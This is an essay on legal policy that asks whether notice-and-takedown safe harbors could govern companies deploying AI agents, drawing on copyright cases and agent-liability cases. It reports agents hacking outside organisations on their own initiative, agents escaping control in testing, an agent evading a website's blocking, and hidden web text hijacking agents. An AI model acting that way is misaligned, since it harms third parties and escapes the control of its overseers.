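# Notice-and-takedown safe harbors as a model for governing companies that deploy AI agents

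## What a safe harbor is, and who builds, runs and uses an AI agent

A safe harbor is a legal rule that shields a party from liability as long as it meets stated conditions. The best-known ones on the internet protect hosting providers (hosts), which are services such as YouTube that store material at a user's request. The United States Congress created one for copyright in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998, and the European Union followed in 2000 with a broader one in its E-Commerce Directive. Under both, a host is not liable for what its users post if it promptly takes down illegal material once it learns of it, usually from a complaint. Lawyers call the complaint procedure notice and takedown.

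A similar question now arises for AI agents. An agent is software built on an AI model that plans and takes actions, such as buying, sending messages or running code, with little step-by-step direction. It can do harm that the company running it neither ordered nor foresaw, much as a host can store a pirated film that nobody on its staff has watched. Whether a safe harbor would suit companies that run agents depends on what hosts had to do under theirs and what protection they got in return.

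### Why hosts needed protection

In the early 1990s, a subscriber uploaded photographs from Playboy to George Frena's computer bulletin board. Playboy sued Frena, who said that he had not uploaded the pictures, had deleted them as soon as he learned of them, and had monitored the board ever since. A federal court in Florida assumed this was true but still found him liable in 1993, because copyright infringement requires neither knowledge nor intent.

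Cotropia and Gibson (2020), in *Convergence and Conflation in Online Copyright*, contrast that ruling with one from California two years later. Dennis Erlich, a Scientology minister turned critic, had posted church writings to Usenet, an early worldwide message board, and within hours copies were on every Usenet server in the world. The church's publishing arm sued Erlich and also Netcom, the company that connected his bulletin board to the internet. The court refused to treat Netcom as having made the copies, and compared it to the owner of a copying machine that the public uses. Once the church had complained, however, Netcom could no longer claim that it didn't know about the postings, and the court left open whether it was liable for leaving them up. The Supreme Court has since narrowed this kind of liability in a case about the internet provider Cox.

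So a host in the mid-1990s could not tell which rule applied to it, and being careful would not protect it from the harsher one, because there was too much to check. The volume kept growing, and by May 2019 users were uploading 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 Report* of 2020. Watching all of it at normal speed would take 30,000 people at all times, and they would still not know which songs in it were licensed. Some providers in the 1990s feared being "sued out of existence", and Congress worried that investors would stay away from the internet just as its uses were becoming clear.

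### Three ways to assign the loss

One answer was to leave the whole loss with the host. A Clinton administration working group recommended this in 1995, in a report known as the White Paper. The group accepted that a host would have to review everything before it appeared, and treated that as part of the "costs of doing business". It argued that besides providing compensation, liability would lead hosts to teach their subscribers about copyright and take precautions. But the cheapest precaution is to stop accepting material from users. Cotropia and Gibson think a cautious company facing the Frena ruling would have done that.

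Congress had gone nearly to the opposite extreme in 1996, with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy*, a court had treated an online service as the publisher of its users' posts because it removed some objectionable ones, which left services that moderated worse off than those that did nothing. Congress overruled the decision by providing that no such service "shall be treated as the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provides. According to *Section 230* (2023), a one-page explainer from the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), the law prevents most civil suits over what other people say, but the protection is not absolute. For example, it doesn't cover copyright claims, because Section 230 leaves intellectual property law unchanged. Where Section 230 does apply, a host can ignore every complaint from a person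 defamed by a post and keep its immunity. The victim can still sue the post's author, who may be anonymous or have no money.

Conditional immunity lies between the two. Congress chose it for copyright in 1998, largely by writing the Netcom ruling into a statute. The host is immune until it learns of the wrong, and then it must act or lose its immunity. The victim is therefore responsible for finding the material and the host for removing it, while the uploader remains liable for posting it.

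Cotropia and Gibson write that YouTube and Facebook might not exist without the DMCA, and the U.S. Copyright Office treats the growth in online services as powerful evidence that the statute met one of its aims. But this growth is weaker evidence for conditional immunity because Section 230 protected the same American companies from most other claims over the same years, so we can't tell which law was responsible. The Office was less satisfied with how well the statute met its other aim, protecting copyright owners, and in 2020 it found the system "unbalanced" (U.S. Copyright Office, *Copyright Office Releases Report on Section 512*).

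### The American rule and the European one

The DMCA's safe harbors are in section 512 of the US copyright statute, and they cover copyright and nothing else. Four kinds of service can qualify: networks that only carry data, services that keep temporary copies to speed up delivery, hosts, and search engines and others that link to material elsewhere. Hosts fall under section 512(c). In the official text, which is in govinfo's *Title 17*, a host owes no damages for infringing material that a user has stored with it if it meets these conditions:

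- It does not know that the material infringes, and is not aware of facts that make the infringement apparent (red-flag knowledge, in lawyers' shorthand). If it gains such knowledge, it removes the material "expeditiously".
- It also removes material expeditiously when it receives a valid notice.
- It does not profit directly from infringement that it has the right and ability to control.
- It has registered a contact for complaints with the Copyright Office. The statutory term for this contact is "designated agent", which has nothing to do with AI.
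- It has a repeat-infringer policy, a rule for ending the accounts of users who offend repeatedly, and it does not interfere with the standard technical measures that copyright owners use to identify their works.

A host does not have to monitor its service to qualify for the safe harbor. A court can still order a qualifying host to block particular material or close a particular account.

The scheme is also optional. No host has to obey a takedown notice, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's public guide, *Section 512 of Title 17*. Congress defined when a host is exempt from paying and left the courts to decide when a host is liable. A host that ignores a notice therefore gives up its safe harbor for that material, but the copyright owner must still prove in court that the host is liable under ordinary copyright law.

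The European rule has the same core. Under Article 14 of the E-Commerce Directive, a host was not liable for what it stored for a user if it had no actual knowledge of illegal activity or information, or if it acted expeditiously to remove the material once it did. Against a claim for damages, it also had to be unaware of facts that made the illegality apparent. In the directive's recitals, available on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the EU's legislators said they were acting because differing national rules on liability were holding back cross-border services. The Digital Services Act replaced the exemption with its own Article 6 on 17 February 2024, as LexisNexis' *EU Digital Services Act* notes. Article 6 keeps the test almost word for word.

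The European rule is broader than section 512. The Act's text, from the Council of the EU, defines "illegal content" as any information that breaches EU law or the law of a member state, whether by itself or through an activity such as selling a product. One article therefore covers pirated films, defamatory posts and advertisements for counterfeit handbags, and the exemption extends to every type of liability, provided that the host has kept to a neutral, technical role. Unlike section 512, the Act also requires hosts to give the public an electronic way to report illegal content and to decide on each report, whether or not they want the exemption.

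Some think the old test should not have survived. In *To Host or Not to Host*, Van de Kerkhof describes it as a balance between hosts, people harmed by illegal content, and the public's freedom of expression. He points out that hosts have since become key infrastructure for public debate and have built sophisticated systems to moderate it, yet their exemption seems, if anything, to have widened.

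### One complaint, from notice to restoration

Suppose a singer finds that a stranger's holiday video on an American video site uses her recording as background music. Under section 512, her complaint would proceed as follows.

1. The singer sends a notice to the site's registered contact, identifying the song and the video and declaring that she has the right to complain. She needs no lawyer, and she need not have registered her copyright.
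2. The site checks that the notice is complete. It does not have to work out whether the video really infringes.
3. The site removes the video or blocks access to it. The statute sets no number of hours for this, and the Copyright Office expects large services to move faster than small ones.
4. The site promptly tells the uploader. If he does nothing, the video stays down and the matter ends.
5. If he believes the removal was a mistake, perhaps because he has a licence, he sends a counter-notice, the formal reply asking for restoration. In it he gives his name and address, swears on penalty of perjury that he believes in good faith that the removal was an error, and accepts the jurisdiction of a US federal court.
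6. The site forwards the counter-notice to the singer and tells her that the video will return in ten business days.
7. The site restores the video between ten and fourteen business days after it received the counter-notice, unless the singer first reports that she has sued the uploader. If hers is an American work, she must register the copyright before she can sue.

No judge or official looks at the video unless the singer goes to court. The site doesn't have to decide who is right, and if it follows the steps in good faith, neither side can make it pay for removing or restoring the video. This is a large part of why the procedure is cheap enough to run at scale. The Copyright Office considers the wait of ten to fourteen days too long to keep lawful speech offline and too short for a copyright owner to prepare a federal lawsuit.

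In the EU, a host that received the same complaint would instead decide for itself whether the video is illegal, tell the singer its decision and, if it removed the video, give the uploader its reasons. On a platform that shows material to the public, the losing side then has at least six months to file a free internal complaint. Either side can also take the dispute to a certified outside body, whose decisions are not binding. EU law sets no fixed date for restoring the video.

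### The parties around a purchasing agent

A host stores material that someone else made, while an AI agent takes actions. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) gives the early example of OpenAI's Operator, which came out in January 2025 and could order groceries or book a flight by typing, clicking and scrolling in a web browser as a person would. Kolt contrasts language models, which produce content on request, with agents, which plan towards a goal and carry out the plan using outside tools, with limited human oversight.

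Suppose a man asks a shopping agent to rent twelve folding chairs for a party on Saturday, for less than $100. The man is the user. The model developer is the company that trained the AI model the agent runs on. The agent deployer, in this case a company with a shopping app, wrote the model's standing instructions, gave it a browser and access to the man's payment card, and offers the resulting agent to the public. The agent relies on tool providers, such as a payment service and a price-comparison feed, and acts on websites whose owners may not realise that the customer is software. An affected third party is anyone harmed by the agent who has no contract with the deployer. One company can fill several of these roles, as OpenAI did when it built Operator on its own models and offered it directly to customers.

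Suppose the errand goes wrong. The agent finds a small rental shop with a slow order page, mistakes each delay for a failure, and places thirty repeat orders, which it cancels on Sunday. By then the shop has held its whole stock of chairs for a weekend and turned other customers away. Its owner has no contract with the deployer, so she is an affected third party as well as the owner of a website on which the agent acted. Several parties may be at fault. The model may handle slow pages badly, the deployer may have set no limit on repeat orders, the user may have typed "keep trying until it works", and the payment service may have returned a false error. The shop's slow page also contributed.

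Real cases can be less clear, because some influences on an agent are hidden from the people it deals with. *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 survey of legal scholarship in The Regulatory Review, gives the example of a developer that uses instructions the user never sees to make a shopping agent favor retailers who share revenue with the developer. Strangers can interfere too. Christoph Busch of the University of Osnabrück warns that hidden text in a web page could trick an agent into buying something against its user's wishes.

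Scholars disagree about how well existing law handles this. Maarten Herbosch of KU Leuven thinks that tort law, the law of compensation for wrongs, needs only targeted refinements. Christina Lee of the University of San Diego sees a gap, because the developers who design and market agents fit none of the categories of agency law, and courts have no clear basis for placing certain duties on them. The AI AGENT Act, a bill Mark Warner introduced in the US Senate in 2026, would require consumer agents to keep records of their actions. Such records would help to reconstruct the thirty orders but would not settle who pays for them.

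One way to decide would be a safe harbor that shields a deployer from liability if it responds promptly to complaints about its agent. Under a rule modeled roughly on section 512, the deployer would owe no damages for harm that its agent did without the deployer's knowledge, provided that it maintains a contact for complaints, quickly stops or corrects the agent when a sound complaint arrives, and cuts off users who repeatedly misuse the agent. The attraction is the same as it was for hosts in 1998. No company can have staff approve every click its agents make, and the shop owner would get a faster and cheaper response than a lawsuit offers.

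But the chair case differs from the holiday video in two ways. The video was still online when the singer complained, so taking it down stopped the harm, whereas the shop owner had lost the weekend's trade before she could have written to anyone. The singer could also sue the uploader, who had chosen to post the video. The man who wanted twelve chairs may have done nothing wrong, and if the deployer is immune as well, nobody may be liable for the shop owner's loss.

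## The liability that a safe harbor protects against

Takedown under section 512 is optional, and hosts comply mainly because ignoring a notice exposes them to a lawsuit they might lose. If courts would rarely hold a host liable anyway, the host has little reason to meet the conditions for protection. Likewise, the value of a safe harbor for companies that deploy AI agents depends on how likely those companies are to owe damages today for what their agents do.

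### When it pays to comply

Let L be the amount a company loses if a court holds it liable. Let p_out be the chance of that loss if the company stays outside the safe harbor, and p_in the smaller chance that remains inside it, since a court may decide that the company missed one of the conditions. Compliance costs C, which includes staff to handle complaints and the fees of any customers whom the company has to cut off. A company that simply weighs expected costs will comply when

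C < (p_out × L) − (p_in × L)

Suppose a company would lose $1,000,000 if held liable, has a 0.5% chance of liability inside the safe harbor, and would spend $30,000 to comply with its conditions. If the chance of liability outside is 5%, the company's expected loss is $50,000 outside and $5,000 inside. The safe harbor is then worth $45,000, which is more than the cost of compliance, so the company complies. If the chance outside is only 1%, the safe harbor is worth $5,000, and the company does better to ignore the conditions. The company breaks even when the chance outside is 3.5%.

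A larger L can make up for a small p_out. If p_out were 1%, the company would comply if it stood to lose more than $6 million. American copyright law works partly this way, because an owner can claim a fixed sum for each work instead of proving what the infringement cost. The sum is between $750 and $30,000, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026). A host with thousands of songs on its servers could therefore have good reason to comply even if it expected to win in court.

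Harm by an agent often lacks this multiplier. Suppose the chair-rental shop lost $5,000 of trade over its weekend of phantom orders. With the same 5% and 0.5% chances, the safe harbor saves the deployer $225 on that incident, and more than 133 such incidents would be needed to justify spending $30,000. The 5% may also be too high, because p_out is the product of several chances. The shop owner has to work out which company ran the agent, decide that a lawsuit is worth the trouble, and win it. If those chances are 50%, 20% and 30%, p_out is 3%.

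The formula leaves out some motives that real companies have with or without a safe harbor. A company that fears bankruptcy will pay more than its expected loss to avoid the risk, and one that wants a licensing deal with record labels may take down their songs even when the law doesn't require it.

### Cox v. Sony

In March 2026 the US Supreme Court brought p_out close to zero for many internet providers. The case involved Cox Communications, which sells internet access to millions of customers. According to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), a monitoring company had notified Cox of more than 160,000 instances of alleged infringement, such as illegal music sharing, linked to its subscribers' addresses. Cox sent warnings and suspended some accounts, but it kept serving subscribers whom the notices had flagged repeatedly.

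Sony and other music companies sued Cox in 2018. Cox had no safe harbor because the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, had already ruled that the company lacked a reasonable policy for ending the accounts of repeat infringers. A jury found Cox liable for its subscribers' infringement and awarded $1 billion.

Copyright law has two kinds of secondary liability, which is liability for a wrong that someone else commits. Vicarious liability falls on a company that profits directly from infringement it has the right and ability to stop. The Fourth Circuit reversed this part of the verdict because Cox charged a flat monthly fee, whatever its customers did online. Contributory liability falls on a company that helps with the infringement. The Fourth Circuit upheld this part, reasoning that Cox was culpable for continuing to supply internet connections to people it knew would use them to infringe.

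The Supreme Court reversed that ruling on March 25, 2026. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven justices, held that contributory liability requires intent, which a copyright owner can prove only by showing that the company induced the infringement or tailored its service to it. The file-sharing company Grokster, for example, induced infringement by marketing its software to former users of Napster. Like the Betamax video recorder, which the Court protected in 1984, an internet connection has many lawful uses. Cox had not promoted the unlawful ones, and its knowledge of what particular subscribers were doing was not enough to make it liable.

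Sony argued that this reading would leave the DMCA's safe harbors with no effect, since a provider that is not liable for keeping repeat infringers as customers does not need protection. The majority answered that the safe harbors are only defenses and do not create liability. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox lacked the necessary intent but objected to limiting contributory liability to two theories. In her view, the majority upset the balance Congress struck in 1998. She wrote that internet providers "no longer face any realistic probability of secondary liability" and so have little reason to keep complying with the safe harbors' conditions.

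The majority reads the statute soundly but doesn't address Sotomayor's point about incentives. Providers wanted the defense in 1998 because knowing of an infringement could make them liable. Cox knew of infringements, didn't meet the safe harbor's conditions, and still escaped the $1 billion verdict. A provider in its position can now save money by not having a repeat-infringer policy and lose almost nothing.

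Hosts face a greater risk of liability than Cox did. A video site that sells advertising beside pirated films may profit directly from them and so could still be vicariously liable, and a site built around piracy could still be found to intend infringement under the Court's test. Hosts that serve Europe must process complaints under the Digital Services Act anyway, and large ones have already paid for the systems to do it. Internet providers will therefore probably relax their compliance first, while big hosts change little. There is little public evidence yet on whether this has happened. Two weeks after the decision, the Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress use its oversight powers to find out whether providers stop complying, and noted that Congress could make some of the DMCA's requirements mandatory.

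### Whose act it is

The Congressional Research Service expects *Cox* to make AI companies harder to sue for infringement by their users. But *Cox* limits secondary liability, which requires that someone else committed the wrong. If a user tells an agent to collect pictures for a brochure and the agent copies a photographer's work, a court could find that the user infringed and the deployer merely supplied a tool, in which case *Cox* protects the deployer. The court could also find that the deployer's own system made the copy. The deployer could then be liable without knowledge or intent, as George Frena was.

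In August 2026, in a case about hacking law, a federal appeals court ruled that the user of an AI agent, rather than the company that offered it, had accessed the website the agent visited. The company, Perplexity, offers a web browser with an agent that can shop for its user. According to Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity that the agent was not allowed on its site. Perplexity kept letting users send the agent there, and got around Amazon's blocking by leaving out the label that would have identified it. Amazon won an order against Perplexity in the lower court, but the Ninth Circuit set it aside on August 4, holding that it was "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers", as quoted in Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026).

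Perplexity refused to act on Amazon's complaint. A host that did the same would lose its safe harbor, but Perplexity didn't need one because the court thought it had probably not broken the hacking laws. The ruling is narrow. It concerned a preliminary order, and the panel noted the limits of its holding, according to Mealey's *9th Circuit Vacates Injunction In Amazon Suit Against Perplexity* (2026). The opinion also relied on how the product worked. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026) quotes the court's finding that the assistant "cannot operate wholly independently" of its user's directions and Perplexity's servers. A court might rule differently on an agent that runs for days on one vague instruction. The Ninth Circuit left its decision in place in September.

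### Hacking without a hacker

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US hacking statute, is a poor fit for cases in which an agent breaks into a computer that neither its user nor its deployer told it to enter. Johnson (2026) explains in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorized. Several AI companies disclosed in 2026 that their agents had hacked outside organizations, but nobody at those companies had told the agents to do it. Leonard Bailey, former head of the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, told Johnson that he would not look to the CFAA for these cases.

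Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, finds the result absurd. He told a Senate hearing that if the published reports of OpenAI's incident said "OpenAI employee" instead of "AI agent", they would read like a criminal indictment with a confession attached. An employee's break-in would be a crime because the employee would have intended it.

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, thinks that the companies have lost this excuse. Only the first company whose agents hacked someone could say it didn't know they might, and after three or four incidents the next one is at least knowing. On this view, each incident works rather like a notice to a host. OpenAI seems to have had many such notices. According to the state's complaint, as reported in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026), the company told California's attorney general that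 it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. But Kajunju's argument stretches the statute, because knowing that agents sometimes break into computers is different from knowing the facts about a particular break-in. In *Cox*, the Supreme Court also gave little weight, at least in copyright, to a company's knowledge that some customers would misuse its service.

Techdirt compares these incidents with the Morris worm, which spread across the early internet in 1988 and led to the conviction of its author, Robert Morris, under the CFAA. Morris had not meant to do so much damage, but he had released a program designed to enter other people's computers. An AI company testing an agent in a closed environment can argue instead that it designed the environment to keep the agent in.

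### What a victim can claim in the United States

In most civil claims, a victim can win by showing that the company was careless, without proving intent. California's AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, removes one defense to such claims. A defendant who "developed, modified, or used artificial intelligence" that is alleged to have harmed the plaintiff cannot argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", according to the text quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). That wording covers developers, deployers and users.

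The legal guide Humanoid Liability points out that under AB 316 a defendant can still argue that it took ordinary care, that the AI did not cause the injury, that nobody could have foreseen the injury, or that the plaintiff shares the blame. If the chair-rental shop were in California, its owner would still have to show that the deployer was careless, perhaps because it set no limit on repeat orders. AB 316 removes a defense without creating liability, so it raises p_out only in cases where that defense would otherwise have worked.

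The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology is testing AB 316. In September 2026 it sued OpenAI over the break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face, relying on a California hacking law that also covers anyone who knowingly "causes" a computer to be accessed without permission. It cites AB 316 to stop OpenAI from defending itself by saying that the agents did the hacking. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". The nonprofit's own injury is the staff time it spent briefing regulators and the public, and it asks for court orders but no damages. Its founder, Tyler Whitmer, said it sued because Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff, had not. If victims as large as Hugging Face stay out of court, p_out is lower than the strength of their claims would suggest.

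Governments can sue instead. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, accusing it of creating a public nuisance and misleading the public about its testing. The state is seeking a court order, the surrender of profits, and $2,500 for each violation. The total penalty depends heavily on what the court counts as a violation. Eighty incidents would come to $200,000, a trivial amount for OpenAI, but counting each person misled as a separate violation could make the total enormous.

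The clearest sign that a company can be directly liable for its software's decisions comes from employment law. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says that employers using screening software from Workday turned him down for more than 100 jobs. He sued Workday in federal court in California, although Workday was not the employer. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent, in the legal sense of acting on their behalf, because they had given it the job of screening out applicants. In May 2025 she allowed applicants over 40 across the country to join the age-discrimination claim.

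Neither ruling in *Mobley v. Workday* decided whether Workday discriminated. But they raise both p_out and L, since a supplier may be liable for decisions made through its software, and to a very large group at once. Workday also cannot defeat the claim just by showing that it meant no harm, because discrimination law covers some practices that exclude a group unintentionally. A deployer of shopping agents has less reason to worry, because the owner of the chair-rental shop has no statute comparable to the federal discrimination statutes, which expressly extend to an employer's agents.

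She could try product liability, the law that holds makers responsible for defective goods. Courts have not settled whether an AI model is a product. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* notes that one court let a product-liability claim over a chatbot proceed in *Garcia v. Character.AI*, but that is only an early step in a case. Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter AI rules, says that developers take advantage of the uncertainty and use contracts to shift responsibility onto smaller deployers, who have little ability to test or fix the model. A small deployer may therefore be more likely than the developer to be held liable, for faults it cannot fix.

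The shop owner has a more basic problem, because her loss was only financial. American courts are reluctant to let a person recover from a stranger whose carelessness caused no injury or property damage. In 2019 the Supreme Court of California rejected claims from local businesses that had lost income when a huge gas leak drove people out of the area. An agent that wastes a stranger's time, ties up her stock or drives away her customers usually causes this kind of loss. The shop owner might have a better claim against the man who wanted the chairs, if her terms of sale charge for late cancellation.

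### Europe's new product liability law

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software as a product, whether the customer installs it or uses it online. Member states must change their national laws by December 9, 2026, and the directive covers products that come onto the market after that date. The victim must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but need not prove that anyone was careless. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and in some cases can presume a defect when the technology is so complex that proving one would be excessively difficult.

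The company that makes the software is liable, and so is a company that substantially modifies a product after its release. A deployer that builds an agent on another company's model and sells it under its own name would probably count as the agent's manufacturer. It will therefore face a more credible threat of liability for some kinds of harm in Europe than in most of the United States.

However, only individuals can claim compensation under the directive, and only for death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data. They cannot claim for property used only for work or data used professionally. If an agent told to tidy a computer deletes a family's photographs, the family may have a claim. The chair-rental shop would not, because its loss was purely financial.

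In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, that would have helped victims in some of the remaining cases. It covered claims that depend on fault and would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a company had broken a duty of care, courts could also have presumed, under certain conditions, that the breach led to what the AI did. In February 2025 the Commission announced it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Victims with claims outside the Product Liability Directive now depend on national law, which varies. French law generally allows claims for purely financial loss caused by carelessness, while German law mostly does not.

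### Bills in Congress

Several American bills would raise p_out directly, though none is law. They differ in whom they would make liable, and so in which companies would have reason to want protection.

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would create federal product liability for AI. The bill covers careless design, careless failure to warn, breach of an express promise, and strict liability for products in an unreasonably dangerous condition, which means the maker pays even if it was careful (Drug & Device Law Blog, 2025). Injured people could sue individually or as a group, and so could a state attorney general or the US Attorney General.

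The bill is aimed mainly at developers. According to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary, a deployer becomes liable if it substantially modifies the system or intentionally misuses it. Otherwise, a deployer can ask the court to dismiss it from the case if the developer is available and solvent (Barnes & Thornburg, *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*, 2025). A deployer's liability would depend largely on what counts as a substantial modification. The deployer of the chair-renting agent wrote its instructions and gave it a browser and a payment card. If a court considered that ordinary use of the model, the deployer could usually be dismissed without a safe harbor, so having one would add little protection.

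A broader Senate bill of 2026 shares much of this design. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*, developers would face claims for financial and reputational harm as well as for injury and property damage. This might give the shop owner the federal claim she now lacks.

Hawley's other bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act with Senator Chris Murphy, deals with hacking. It would amend the CFAA so that prosecutors no longer have to show that a human intended the break-in. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) describes the bill's two tests for liability. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause hacking damage. A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent was capable of hacking and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. Both would face criminal as well as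 civil liability. Murphy has said that executives could go to jail, and a sum of money for L doesn't fully capture that threat.

The bill's words "should have known" would make a large difference. Under the present statute a developer can point out that nobody on its staff knew about the break-in, but under the bill a record of earlier incidents would be strong evidence against the developer. Reports conflict on whether the bill has been introduced. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reported on October 1 that the senators had introduced it, while LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, described it a day later as a plan.

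Representative Lori Trahan would go further. On October 7, 2026, she released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. In the earlier example, if this rule doubled a victim's chance of winning from 30% to 60% and nothing else changed, p_out would rise from 3% to 6%. A safe harbor would then be worth $55,000 to a company with $1 million at stake, so the company would pay the $30,000 to comply.

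Congress could also lower p_out. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators are drafting a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies but override state AI laws. Depending on its final wording, such a law could override AB 316.

### Whether existing law is enough

The Trump administration says it prefers lawsuits to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that making creators liable for what they build is the best way to guarantee safety. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, likewise argues that existing liability law works better than new regulation, according to Stanciuc's *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (2026). The argument has some merit, because legislators cannot list in advance everything an agent might do wrong, whereas a court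 can judge each case on its facts. Ohm told the Senate hearing that the common law, the body of rules that judges develop case by case, is flexible enough to apply old liability principles to new situations, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, disagrees that existing rules reach far enough. He warns that agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". In *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, Rossini (2026) also finds that essential gaps remain, especially for model developers. Ohm partly agrees. He thinks the need to prove intent limits criminal law, and he wants Congress to let consumers sue under the CFAA and to impose strict liability for serious injuries and deaths.

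Bessent's argument works only if the threat of a lawsuit is real, and that threat depends heavily on the type of harm. When a deployer's obvious carelessness leads an agent to physically injure someone, the victim has a familiar claim, so the deployer has good reason to take precautions. The threat is much weaker when the loss is purely financial or when an agent breaks into a computer without anyone intending it to. Weil's warning is most convincing in these cases, although *Mobley* shows that courts can extend an old statute to new software without waiting for a legislature.

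A deployer offered a safe harbor today would make the same distinction. It might gladly answer complaints in exchange for immunity from injury or discrimination claims, where it risks liability. The public would lose the most from that exchange, because those lawsuits are the ones most likely to make the company careful. The deployer would probably turn down the same offer for the shop owner's thirty orders unless Congress first made it liable to her.

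## Who qualifies for protection: hosts, and companies whose own systems act

To qualify for a safe harbor, a company must also provide a service that handles other people's material. American and European rules both require this, though they test for it differently. A company that deploys an agent would struggle to pass either test, because no one else supplies the orders its agent places or the messages it sends.

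### Storage at the direction of a user

Section 512(c) protects a host only against claims that arise "by reason of the storage at the direction of a user". Universal Music sued Veoh, a video site whose software converted each upload to a standard format and let other people watch or download it. Universal argued that the quoted words covered little more than keeping files on a server. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected that argument in 2013. It treated the conversion as part of the storage because users upload videos so that others can see them and Veoh's software converted them automatically.

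Courts have had more difficulty when people at the company chose the material. When Viacom sued YouTube, the Second Circuit held in 2012 that the site did not lose its protection by using software to suggest related videos. But YouTube had also picked some videos by hand and licensed them to Verizon, and the court did not decide whether those were still stored at a user's direction.

In *Mavrix v. LiveJournal* (2017), moderators of a celebrity-gossip forum read every submission and published about a third of them. Most of the moderators were volunteers, but LiveJournal, the host, paid their leader. Mavrix, a photo agency, found twenty of its pictures on the forum. The Ninth Circuit held that if the moderators were LiveJournal's agents in the legal sense, their decisions to publish counted as the company's own, and LiveJournal might lose the safe harbor. Payment alone is not decisive. A year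 earlier, another appeals court had held that paid contributors to the news site Examiner.com were still "users", since the site had not told them to post the infringing photographs.

*Mavrix* poses a problem for deployers that want safe-harbor protection. An AI agent does much the same job as LiveJournal's moderators, choosing what to do within limits a company has set. Software isn't a legal person, so it can't be an agent in the court's sense. But if a volunteer's choices can count as the company's own, it is hard to see why its software's choices should not.

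### Control and financial benefit

A host also loses protection if it profits directly from infringement that it has the right and ability to control. Read literally, the control condition would defeat the safe harbor, because every host can delete what it stores and has to do so to comply.

The Second Circuit therefore held in the YouTube case that control takes "something more" than the ability to remove or block material. One example it gave was Cybernet, an age-checking service for pornographic websites, which monitored the sites in its network and gave them detailed instructions on layout and content. Inducing people to infringe, as Grokster did, could also amount to control. The Ninth Circuit took the same approach in 2013 against Gary Fung, who had personally helped users of his site isoHunt find and play pirated films. But Vimeo won in the Second Circuit in 2025, although its employees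 had commented on users' videos and promoted some as "Staff Picks".

The congressional committees that drafted the DMCA explained that a flat fee from every customer would not normally count as a direct financial benefit, but a fee would count if the value of the service lay in access to infringing material.

If Congress copied these words into a law on AI agents, almost every deployer would have control in this sense. The deployer of the chair-renting agent, for example, wrote its standing instructions, chose its tools, and could have capped repeat orders before anyone complained, which is at least as much control as Cybernet had over its sites. Protection would therefore depend on how deployers charged their customers. A deployer that charged a monthly subscription would probably be protected, while one that took a commission on each purchase would appear to benefit directly from the thirty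 orders. Deployers would then switch to subscriptions without making their agents any safer.

### Europe's neutral host

The European test comes from the Court of Justice of the European Union, which interprets EU law for national courts. In *Google France* (2010), Louis Vuitton complained that Google let advertisers buy trademarks as keywords, so people who searched for Louis Vuitton saw advertisements for imitations of its products. The Court held that Google could count as a host of the advertisements if its role was "merely technical, automatic and passive", so that it neither knew of nor controlled what it stored. Neither charging for the advertisements nor matching keywords to searches made Google's role active. Helping to write an advertisement or choose its keywords might have, and the Court left the French courts to decide whether Google had done either.

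The next year the Court applied the test to eBay, where L'Oréal had found counterfeits and unauthorised imports on sale. The Court considered that eBay could store sellers' listings, set the terms of sale and take a percentage of the price while remaining neutral. But eBay lost protection for any offer that it had promoted or had helped the seller to present better. A host can therefore play an active role in some of its material without losing protection for the rest.

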